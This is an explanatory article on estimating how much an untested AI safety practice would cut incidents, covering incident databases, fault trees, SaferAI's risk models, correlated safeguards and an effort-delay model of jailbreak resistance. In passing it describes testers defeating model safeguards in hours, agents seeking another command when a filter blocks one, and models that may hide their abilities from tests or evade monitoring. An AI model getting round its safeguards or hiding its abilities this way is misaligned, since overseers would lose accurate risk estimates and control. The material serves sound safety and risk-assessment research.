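# Estimating how much an untested AI safety practice would reduce incidents

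## What is being estimated and why direct data are missing

An AI safety practice is anything a developer, user or regulator does to prevent incidents, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, commissioning an outside audit, or requiring companies to report failures. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to a defined kind of harm. Developers, regulators and insurers often have to decide whether to adopt, require or reward a practice before anyone has used it widely enough to measure its effect on incidents, so they have to estimate that effect from indirect evidence.

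### Two rates, one of them never observed

The effect of a practice is a comparison between two incident rates. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use over which someone counts them: conversations, say, or hours of work by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). One of the two is the rate with the practice in place. The other, the baseline rate, is the rate that would occur without the practice, over the same period and the same use. The relative reduction is the share of the baseline that the practice removes:

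relative reduction = 1 − (rate with the practice ÷ rate without it)

Only one of these rates ever occurs. A company that installs a filter in March will see April's incidents with the filter, but never without it. It can compare April with February, but models, users and tasks all change in between. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wrote that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and concluded that models built on past losses will always lag behind. Giving the filter to only some customers would allow a better comparison, but this is possible only once someone has started deploying the practice.

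For example, suppose agents work ten million hours in a year at a baseline rate of one incident per million hours, which gives ten incidents. A practice prevents 60% of incidents wherever developers apply it, and they apply it to 80% of the hours. Its coverage, the share of exposure it reaches, is therefore 80%. The covered hours now produce 3.2 incidents on average instead of eight, and the uncovered hours still produce two. The total falls from 10 to 5.2, a relative reduction of 48%, which is 0.6 × 0.8.

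The multiplication works only if covered and uncovered use have the same baseline incident rate, and often they won't. Careful operators tend to adopt safety practices first, and they may have had fewer incidents to begin with. If four of the same ten incidents fall in the covered hours and six in the uncovered ones, the practice prevents 60% of four, or 2.4 incidents. The overall reduction drops to 24%, even though the practice and its coverage haven't changed. If the practice instead covers the riskiest use, the reduction rises above 48%. Coverage is a proxy for the correct multiplier, which is the share of baseline incidents that fall within the covered use.

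The 60% figure may also not hold outside the laboratory. Medical researchers distinguish efficacy, the effect of a treatment under test conditions, from effectiveness, its effect in ordinary use. Similarly, a filter that blocks 60% of harmful requests in a laboratory may block fewer once attackers have had a month to study it, or once an operator has loosened it because customers complained. If the 60% falls to 40% in use, 80% coverage yields an overall reduction of 32%, again assuming equal baselines.

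Chance also makes the effect hard to measure, even with a perfect incident log. If incidents occur independently at an average of ten a year, about 7% of years will have five or fewer without any new practice. When incidents are this rare, a single good year after rollout is weak evidence that the practice works. For the most severe harms, there may be no incidents to count before or after rollout.

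### Why past incidents rarely supply the baseline

The two best-known collections of AI incidents don't provide a baseline rate, although AI systems have been causing incidents for years and several organisations record them. These collections are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to fill, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

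The AI Incident Database and the OECD define incidents differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, while the OECD reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and classifies near misses separately as hazards. Legal definitions also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires harm that has already occurred, whereas California's law on frontier AI also counts certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, before anyone is hurt. The paper also lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure, or one model's failure across many deployments, counts as one incident or many.

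A practice can turn harms into near misses, as when a human reviewer catches an agent's mistake just before it takes effect. If a database counts both as incidents, the practice's measured effect could be zero.

Both collections depend heavily on the press, which affects which events they include. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that unreported incidents are absent and that large, English-speaking AI companies are overrepresented. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds a bias by type of harm. Sudden and legally visible events make news, but a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single reportable event. A practice aimed at dependence would therefore have almost no recorded incidents to reduce.

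Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, break the problem into three quantities that any raw incident count combines: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how likely an event is to be noticed and reported. A rising count could come from any of them. Epidemiologists face the same problem when case numbers rise because more people are taking tests.

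The researchers also checked the press record against a better source, California's register of self-driving car collisions. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage each year. From 2019 to early 2025, the AI Incident Database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state's register had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123 (1 would be perfect agreement), and it remained statistically insignificant when the researchers shifted one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting. They also sorted each month into phases such as "rapid expansion", once from each source, and the two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

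Part of that gap arises because the state's register includes minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that do not belong in a newspaper. The comparison therefore shows that nobody could recover the collision rate from press reports, but not that the press misses serious crashes.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million miles trended downward. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as growth in driving offsetting a falling risk per mile. This is plausible, but the downward trend is statistically weak (p = 0.274, meaning that a slope at least this steep would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if there were no trend). Data on use are relatively good for self-driving cars, but for fraud and other harms involving deepfakes, the same researchers had no count of use. They relied instead on the number of people who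 had bookmarked eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Without figures for how much AI was used, the same incident counts can look like deterioration or improvement. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. It presents the counts, without an accompanying measure of use, as a sign that documented harm is accelerating and that deployment is outrunning safety assurance.

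Trout and colleagues tried to measure incidents relative to use. They built an index of incidents from four sources (the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits) and an index of usage from five, including active users, volume of text processed and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by roughly 80% over the two years. If use grew at that rate, the one-year rise in Stanford's incident count from 233 to 362 would mean about two-thirds fewer incidents per unit of use.

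The direction of the 80% fall is better supported than its size. The direction held in 44 of the 45 variants in which the researchers dropped one or two of their sources. But dividing database incidents by business spending on AI models gives a fall of 91% over two years, while the only pairing that takes both numbers from one company, OpenAI's moderation actions against daily ChatGPT messages, gives a fall of only 12.5% over the one year it covers. Trout and colleagues point out that heavier spending on detection uncovers more violations, which may have made the fall look smaller than it was. They also acknowledge that they have only three annual data points and that their index adds together harms, allegations in court and misuse that a company stopped in time. A baseline is an absolute rate, which they did not attempt because their sources measure things too different to combine into one.

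Companies hold better data than the public does, at least on exposure, but their incident counts also have gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. A developer that invests in detection will also find more incidents, so a safety practice introduced alongside better monitoring can appear to increase incidents.

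### Who needs the estimate anyway

Regulation already depends on estimates of this kind. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires companies to state "the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk", in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that estimate should draw on models of how harm might unfold, tests of the AI model and monitoring after release. In the code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" the effectiveness of their measures.

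The relative reduction is the proportion by which safeguards lower the probability of harm, which is different from the probability that remains with them in place. Converting one into the other requires knowing the baseline, the probability of harm without the safeguards. Someone who doesn't know the baseline can still judge the remaining probability acceptable, and company policies allow this.

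Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to addressing the question directly. It separates inherent risk, which a model poses without safeguards, from residual risk, which remains with them in place, and makes proportionality central to deciding "whether a particular mitigation has sufficiently reduced the risk to acceptable levels". The factors Google weighs include the effectiveness of the safeguards, what other public models can already do, and how often related events have happened in the past, which is effectively a baseline. But Google assesses inherent risk by testing a model's abilities against set thresholds, which doesn't produce an incident rate from which to calculate a percentage reduction, and the company concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

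Other developers ask for something similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to regular reports that discuss how well its safeguards work and analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy the EU code, says the company estimates the severity and probability of harm for several classes of risk, where practicable using tiers that describe what a model could help someone do. These tiers rank capability but don't give the chance that harm follows.

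Outside reviewers have found this part of company policy thin. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such policies against practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that copied the best commitments among its peers would have scored only 39%, the lowest ceiling of the four areas they examined. They scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all issued new documents since. Methods for estimating residual risk were also immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, reported in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that some developers and outside researchers had begun to explore structured ways to derive such estimates from tests of safeguards.

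Insurers need to estimate the relative reduction because a discount for a safeguard depends on the share of losses they expect it to prevent. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set prices partly by the safeguards a customer has installed and use test scores in place of the loss history they lack.

### What can stand in for the missing counts

Several kinds of evidence inform different parts of the estimate. A causal model describes the steps that lead to an incident and what changes when one step is altered. Given numbers for each step, it can translate an effect on one step, such as fewer harmful answers, into an effect on incidents. Tests before release supply some of those numbers, but they measure efficacy only on the attacks and tasks the testers thought of.

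Records of past incidents are still useful here, even though they fail as a baseline. Analysts can read each case and judge whether the practice would have prevented it. This gives the share of recorded incidents that the practice would have prevented, without requiring an exposure figure, but the result carries all the biases of press coverage. Data from other industries can inform estimates of effectiveness and coverage by showing how much of a practice's expected benefit remained in ordinary use and how long adoption took.

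Experts can estimate any of these quantities and give a range, including a baseline for harms that have never occurred, for which their judgement may be nearly the only evidence. Coverage is the only input that a developer can often get from its own deployment records. The baseline usually has to come from a mixture of sources, and its range should be wide because so few counts of incidents exist. Incidents recorded after rollout can then begin to narrow that range.

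## Models that break an incident into steps

To estimate the effect of a safety practice with a causal model, an analyst changes only the numbers that the practice directly affects, such as the chance that a phishing email gets past a company's filter. The analyst then recalculates the incident rate and compares it with the original.

### Changing a number and finding it changed

Changing a number in this way is different from looking up cases where the number already has the new value. Suppose that, without human approval of risky actions, AI agents at careful companies have one incident per million hours and those at careless companies have three. Approval halves the rate for either group. If only the careful companies adopt it, a survey will show 0.5 incidents per million hours with approval and 3 without. That looks like an 83% reduction, but the true reduction is 50%. The rest of the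 gap comes from other things careful companies do, like keeping backups and limiting what agents can access.

Statisticians write the surveyed rate as P(incident | approval), and the rate if someone imposed approval as P(incident | do(approval)). On a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, imposing approval means erasing the arrows that lead into it (here, the one from carefulness) and keeping the rest. This also assumes that everything else stays fixed. If reviewers pay less attention once they know a filter is running, the filter changes two numbers, and the diagram needs an arrow from the filter to the reviewers.

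Researchers can sometimes make the change themselves in an experiment. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) traces loss of control over an AI system to several factors, including misaligned motives and the evasion of monitoring. The researchers retrained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to improve specific factors and then retested it. Its average failure rate fell from 0.32 to 0.25, a relative reduction of 22%, though this is a reduction in test failures rather than incidents. Training only on the model's diagnosed weaknesses worked as well as training on all the factors, while training on a single factor lowered the rate only to 0.28.

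### From one multiplier to trees and networks

The crudest model has a single number for all safeguards together. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, a framework for AI agents in finance and other regulated fields, defines the risk that remains as

residual risk = (1 − κ) × risk without controls

where κ is the effectiveness of the controls, from 0 to 1. Dixon suggests estimating κ from incident counts: if human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 0.8. But an untested practice has no "after" count, and κ is just the relative reduction under another name. Splitting the incident into steps helps because someone may be able to measure or judge the effect on one step even when nobody can judge the effect on the whole.

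Engineers in the nuclear and aviation industries have long used tree diagrams to break incidents into steps. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where something can succeed or fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, then on whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, on whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

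A fault tree works backward from the harm to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR gates. For example, an AI agent deletes a customer database only if it issues the command, it has permission to delete, and the filter misses the command. The agent may issue the command because it misread its instructions, or because it obeyed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm. Both include the permission and the filter, and they differ only in why the agent issued the command. Training the agent to ignore hidden instructions blocks only the combination that involves the attacker, while removing its permission to delete blocks both.

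Safety engineers also join the two trees into a "bow-tie", with the causes of a critical event on the left and its consequences on the right. Practices that address the causes make the event rarer, while those that address the consequences, like a tested plan for restoring the database, limit the damage and may leave the number of incidents unchanged. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to state whether it refers to incidents or to harm.

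Trees work poorly when one cause affects several steps. A skilled attacker is better at both breaking in and avoiding detection, so the two successes tend to occur together. A Bayesian network can represent this with a graph in which each node is an event or quantity whose probabilities depend on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Attacker skill becomes a node with arrows to both steps. The network can also be updated with new evidence. If someone observes a break-in, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises, and so does the probability that the attacker will escape detection.

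That kind of updating works even if some arrows point the wrong way, because several graphs can often fit the same probabilities. But estimating the effect of a practice requires the arrows to run from cause to effect. Touzet and colleagues warn that the graph is a strong assumption and can be difficult to validate in full.

### SaferAI's method

The most developed application of these tools to AI is a six-step method that SaferAI, a research organisation, published in December 2025 in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick indicators of what an AI system can do (in practice, benchmark scores), have experts or language models translate those scores into new values for the parts, and combine everything by simulation in a Bayesian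 network. The method measures uplift, the added chance or amount of harm when someone who wants to cause it has access to an AI system. Its baseline is a world in which attackers get no help from AI, rather than a world without a given safety practice.

For deliberate misuse, the core of the model is a product:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance that all steps succeed × damage per success

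Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, and an attack has three necessary steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The chance that all three succeed is 5%, so there are 100 successful attacks a year. If each does $200,000 of harm, the expected annual harm is $20 million. A safety practice that cuts the first probability from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the overall chance to 2%, successful attacks to 40 and expected harm to $8 million, a reduction of 60%.

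The 60% would be the same with 1,000 groups or with different odds at the other steps, because dividing one total by the other cancels those factors. An analyst can therefore estimate the relative reduction without knowing the baseline rate, but only if the practice does not change the other factors.

Two gates supply the chance of success. When an attacker needs every step, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities:

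P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each probability here is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent. When any one of several routes is enough, an OR gate gives the chance that at least one works:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

This version assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. SaferAI adds a CHOICE gate for cases where taking one route rules out the others, as when an attacker must smuggle data out through either a covert network channel or an insider's USB stick.

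Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term, the probability that the attack succeeds by some route that isn't in the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't listed every route. Leaving out the leak makes total risk look too low and a safety practice look more effective than it is. The omission matters more for estimating the practice's effect than for estimating total risk. Suppose two routes succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The OR gate gives 0.44, and a practice that closes the first route lowers this to 0.2, a reduction of 55%. With a leak of 0.1, the same practice lowers the probability from about 0.50 to 0.28, a reduction of 44%.

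### What the nine cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. Human experts estimated the uplift for ransomware against small companies, and language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the other eight scenarios.

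In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing. Estimated harm fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the language models' prediction that AI tools would hinder such attackers, and partly to an artefact. The language models often replaced the original long-tailed ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowered the average, and a fall produced this way is weak evidence that AI reduces those risks.

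None of the four factors in the product drove the increase in every scenario, and attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The report's summary lists three tactics where AI helped most: gaining initial access, running malicious code, and "impact", meaning final acts like encrypting a victim's files. The detailed results add two more, moving through a network and gaining higher privileges. In some scenarios, AI lowered the estimated chance of initial access while total harm rose. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

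In a product of necessary steps, a 60% cut at any step has the same effect on the total, whether or not AI made that step easier. Such results are therefore a less useful guide to where safeguards belong than how large a cut the practice can achieve at each step and how many attacks avoid that step.

SaferAI says its method can be used to estimate the effect of mitigations, but none of the nine models demonstrates this. The researchers held defences constant and assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities. They suggest that a later version could account for a developer's safeguards by also multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this out because attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading AI models.

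Such a multiplier should apply only to the harm that AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly multiplies attack volume, success probability and harm per success, then subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with AI for each route. Suppose the 100 successful attacks above all involved AI, and the same groups would have caused $15 million of harm without it instead of $20 million. A safeguard that denies 60% of the groups access to AI would remove 60% of the extra $5 million, so total harm would fall by $3 million, or 15%. AI-assisted attacks would fall by 60%, because the groups that lose access would continue without AI and no longer be counted as AI incidents. A regulator who looked only at AI incidents would therefore estimate the reduction in harm at four times its actual size.

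### Bypass and route switching

Cutting one step's probability from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces incidents by 60% only if every incident passes through that step. If 30% of incidents bypass it, the practice affects only the other 70%, and the reduction falls to 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If developers also apply the practice to only 80% of exposure, and covered and uncovered exposure would be equally risky without it, the reduction falls to about 34%.

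Attackers whom the practice blocks may also try another route. Suppose half of them do, and they are half as likely to succeed on it as they would have been on the original route without the practice. Then a quarter of the incidents that the practice would otherwise have prevented still happen.

| Assumption added | Incidents prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every incident passes through the step | 60 |
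| 30% of incidents bypass the step | 42 |
| The practice covers 80% of exposure | 33.6 |
| A quarter of prevented incidents return by another route | 25.2 |

In general, the reduction is e × (1 − b) × c × (1 − s), where e is the cut at the step, b the share of incidents that bypass it, c the coverage and s the share of prevented incidents that return by another route. If every blocked attacker finds an equally good route, s is 1 and the practice doesn't reduce incidents. If the new route is better than the old one, s exceeds 1 and the practice increases incidents. Some attackers may instead give up for good, which would lower the number of attempts in later months and make the reduction larger than the figure in the table.

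Bypass and switching are easy to confuse in data. Bypass describes incidents that never involved the step, so past cases can help show how common it is. Switching begins only after the practice is adopted, so earlier records cannot measure it directly. Touzet and colleagues describe the related error of treating each phishing attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution. Attackers learn from their failures, so a model that ignores learning will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

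Accidents involve less switching because nobody is trying to cause them, but it can still happen. For example, if a filter blocks an agent's command, the agent may look for another command that does the same thing so it can finish its task.

The estimated reduction also depends on whose incidents are counted. If users blocked by a developer's safeguard move to a competitor's model, that developer's incidents fall by the full amount, but the total across all developers hardly changes. The larger reduction is the right one for the developer's insurer to use, and the smaller one is right for a regulator.

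### Why safeguards do not simply multiply

Developers usually add a new practice to existing ones. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Suppose instead that a shared weakness, such as a rare language that neither filter handles well, defeats both in 5% of cases. In the remaining 95%, each misses about 5.3% independently, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. Together they then miss slightly more than 5%. Adding the second filter therefore cuts misses by 90% if the two are independent but by only about 47% if they share the weakness, even though it misses 10% of attacks on its own in both cases.

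The error grows with the number of layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They also compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude, from theoretical analysis, that many of the conditions that would make one technique fail would also make others fail.

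Measurements on AI agents resemble the two-filter example. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The others were "judges", language models that read the action and give a verdict. Among 560 actions that deserved blocking, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4% on their own. The rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

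A company that already uses one of these judges would therefore halve its misses by adding the other, but would cut them by 88% by adding the rules, even though the rules are less accurate alone. Using judges from different vendors added little independence. Yang also found that improving one safeguard may not improve the combined system. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems lowered the rule set's own miss rate by about a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

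Yang detected no dependence between the failures of rules and judges in this sample, but that doesn't establish that they fail independently. Nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked on a set of cloud and infrastructure tasks they weren't written for. The results also depended on how Yang counted cases that a safeguard referred to a human. One judge missed 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Which figure is right depends on whether a human is there and makes the right decision.

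Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because programmers with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also cites a recent test in which a majority vote among programs written by five AI models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

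Shared difficulty can produce this pattern even without a common design flaw. Yang tried to separate the two explanations for the judges but couldn't. Difficult cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. Testers can still estimate joint performance without knowing the cause if they run the safeguards together on the same cases and count what gets past all of them.

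When no joint test exists, a Bayesian network can represent the dependence with a common parent, such as a node for whether an attack exploits the shared weakness. If the modellers can't name a common cause, they can use a copula, a function that links several probabilities while leaving each one unchanged. SaferAI's cyber models don't use copulas. Its methodology paper also describes a common cause that would affect every model. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system hides them, all the estimates based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh any other parameter.

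### Whether to model the steps at all

Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts to estimate total damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did this for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. When the experts assumed that AI with the relevant ability was widely available, their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

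Critics of SaferAI's approach think that asking experts directly for the total will often give a better estimate. An expert can draw on everything known about an AI system instead of its score on one benchmark, and can allow for reactions that are left out when fixed numbers are multiplied together. For instance, attacks may become more frequent once they are profitable, and defenders may spend more as their losses grow.

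Such reactions can greatly change the estimated effect of a practice. Suppose a success earns the group $200,000 in the attack whose chance of success fell from 5% to 2%. If each attempt costs $5,000, the group's average result per attempt falls from a $5,000 profit to a $1,000 loss. A group that understands this will stop, and the reduction is 100% instead of 60%. If an attempt costs only $1,000, attacking is still profitable on average, and the group may make more attempts to recover its lost income, which would bring the reduction below 60%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

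The critics also doubt that agreement on narrow questions is a good sign. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The modeller chooses how to combine them, so asking experts only about the steps hides that disagreement.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that older studies of expert judgement support breaking a quantity into parts. Experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, whereas a written scenario makes them answer the same question. A single total also can't show where the risk comes from. The researchers agree that the fixed structure is a serious weakness. They could add links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate each link and might do so badly. They also accept that accuracy gained on the steps may be lost when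 the model combines them. They would like to check their step-by-step results against direct estimates, but they have lacked the time and money to collect both.

The case for breaking an incident into steps is stronger when the goal is to estimate a practice's effect. With the direct question, experts would have to estimate total damage with and without the practice, and the uncertainty in those totals could easily be larger than the difference between them. GovAI's experts, who estimated total damage, disagreed about which safeguards would reduce it most. With a model of steps, experts need only estimate how much the practice changes one part of the model, which a test can sometimes measure. The direct question is still useful for finding what the model leaves out. An analyst can show experts the calculated reduction and ask how attackers, users and defenders would respond to it, then add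 the missing routes and reactions and recalculate.

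## Models of how much effort a safeguard adds

Many safeguards against misuse work by slowing people down. Someone who wants harmful help from an AI assistant may eventually get past its refusals and filters, but each obstacle takes time, and some people give up first. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a model of this effect with Redwood Research, the MATS training programme and MIT. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the model turns the effort testers need to evade safeguards into an estimate of harm. It describes the whole attempt with a single curve, the chance of success plotted against time spent, instead of giving each step its own probability as models of event chains do.

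### Shifting the success curve

The model compares three situations: nobody has an AI assistant, people have one without safeguards, and people have the same one with safeguards. In each of them,

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the average damage per success. The function f(t) is the probability density of the time t that people are willing to spend before they stop, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends that much time. The integral over all times from zero upward gives the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

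Only the success curve differs between the situations. With p_none for no AI, p_AI for AI without safeguards and p_safe for AI with them, the harm that the safeguarded assistant adds is

uplift = a × D × ∫ [p_safe(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

The safeguard's relative reduction compares the harm under p_safe with the harm under p_AI. As in the event-chain models, a and D cancel out because the safeguard doesn't change them.

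Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f and the curve without AI. With the help of tests of the assistant's dangerous abilities, they also estimate p_AI and Q, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per week. Paid testers supply the remaining input, E(r), which is the total extra time it takes to get r such requests past the safeguards. The safeguarded curve then follows from

p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_AI(r/Q)

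In other words, someone who makes r requests reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) later. Suppose a novice would make 20 requests a week for ten weeks, and the safeguards add an hour to each of those 200 requests. The extra 200 hours amount to five 40-hour weeks, so the novice needs 15 weeks to reach the chance of success that ten weeks would have given without the safeguards.

### A worked example

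Suppose people make 20 attempts a year. An attempt takes ten weeks with AI and 40 weeks without it, and anyone who persists that long has a 10% chance of success. The time people are willing to keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten weeks, so the share still trying after t weeks is e^(−t/10).

| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
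|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| AI without safeguards | 10 | 36.8% | 0.74 |
| AI with a 5-week delay | 15 | 22.3% | 0.45 |
| AI with a 20-week delay | 30 | 5.0% | 0.10 |

The 5-week delay lowers expected successes from 0.74 to 0.45 a year, a reduction of 39%. Excluding the 0.04 successes a year that would happen without AI, the figure falls from 0.70 to 0.41, a reduction of 41%. Once the delay exceeds 30 weeks, working without AI is faster, so a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant. No safeguard on the assistant can therefore prevent more than 95% of the successes.

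The exponential distribution is only a convenient choice, and the result for long delays depends heavily on it. A Pareto distribution with a minimum of two weeks and an exponent of 1.25 has the same ten-week mean, but the share of people still trying after t weeks is (2/t)^1.25. Half give up within three and a half weeks, compared with about seven under the exponential, while a few keep trying for a very long time.

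The exponential and Pareto models give similar reductions for a 5-week delay (39% and 40%), but for a 20-week delay the reduction is about 86% under the exponential and about 75% under the Pareto. They differ because, under the exponential, 39% of the remaining attackers quit in every further five weeks, whereas under the Pareto, those who have lasted longest are the least likely to quit soon, so each further week removes a smaller share. Knowing attackers' average patience isn't enough to determine which figure is right. That would take data on the few very persistent attackers, who are the hardest to study.

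The number of successes due to AI, however, falls by about 91% under either distribution. More people succeed after a 20-week delay under the Pareto distribution, but most of them would have persisted for 40 weeks and succeeded without AI. An analyst who reports only the reduction in uplift would miss that the two distributions give different estimates of total harm.

### How long real tests have taken

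The delay in the example is five weeks, while published tests report minutes or hours. The AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second. In 2026 the institute took six hours to get past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The delay also varies with the kind of harm. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole assistant would be misleading.

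These times can't simply replace the five weeks, because they measure how long it took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. If the method keeps working, E(r) stops growing after the initial search, however many requests follow. Adding seven hours once to a ten-week attempt would reduce successes in the exponential example by less than 2%. The institute expects novices to take far longer than its experts, but even if they took ten times as long, the reduction would be only 16%.

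A larger delay has to come from recurring obstacles, such as safeguard repairs and account bans. In the institute's worked case, a hypothetical developer repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours. During testing, it also repairs them after every three successful requests, because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. Without that rule, a tester could find one weakness and use it for every test request, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are in use. The developer separately measures how much time bans add and combines the results.

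Effort can also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models by the cost of reliably defeating their safeguards. Two models' safeguards failed for under $300, and the other two models' safeguards held. The same integral works with money if f describes the budgets that attackers are willing to spend, but someone has to estimate those budgets. For the two models whose safeguards held, the test gives only a lower bound on the cost, and therefore on the reduction in incidents. Effort in automated testing is even harder to convert. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and there is no obvious way to convert those hours into weeks of a novice's work.

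Testers and developers must also agree on what counts as getting past a safeguard. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A separate problem, which affects every kind of pre-release test, is that the delay measured in a laboratory may differ from the delay in ordinary use.

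### Which way the assumptions push

The researchers list six assumptions behind their equations and concede that some are false. They think a developer can compensate by using cautious inputs, but the developer must know whether each error makes the result too high or too low.

The model assumes that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work. If someone could cause serious harm in a day with a handful of requests, the model would omit that harm, and a safeguard that adds an hour per request would barely slow them down. The model would then underestimate the remaining risk and overestimate the safeguard's effectiveness.

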